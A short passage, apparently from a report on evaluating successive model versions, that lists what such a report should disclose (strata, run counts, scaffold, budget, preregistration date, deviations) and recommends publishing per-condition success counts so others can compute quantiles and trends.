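Besides these figures and their intervals, the report should give the strata and their weights, the numbers of conditions and runs, the scaffold and budget, and the number of candidates tested. It should also give the share of conditions in which no run succeeded, the date the evaluator fixed the plan, and every departure from it. The most useful addition is a file giving the number of successes for each version in each condition, with code names for private conditions. Other researchers could then calculate any quantile, and fit a trend once several releases had gone through the same test.
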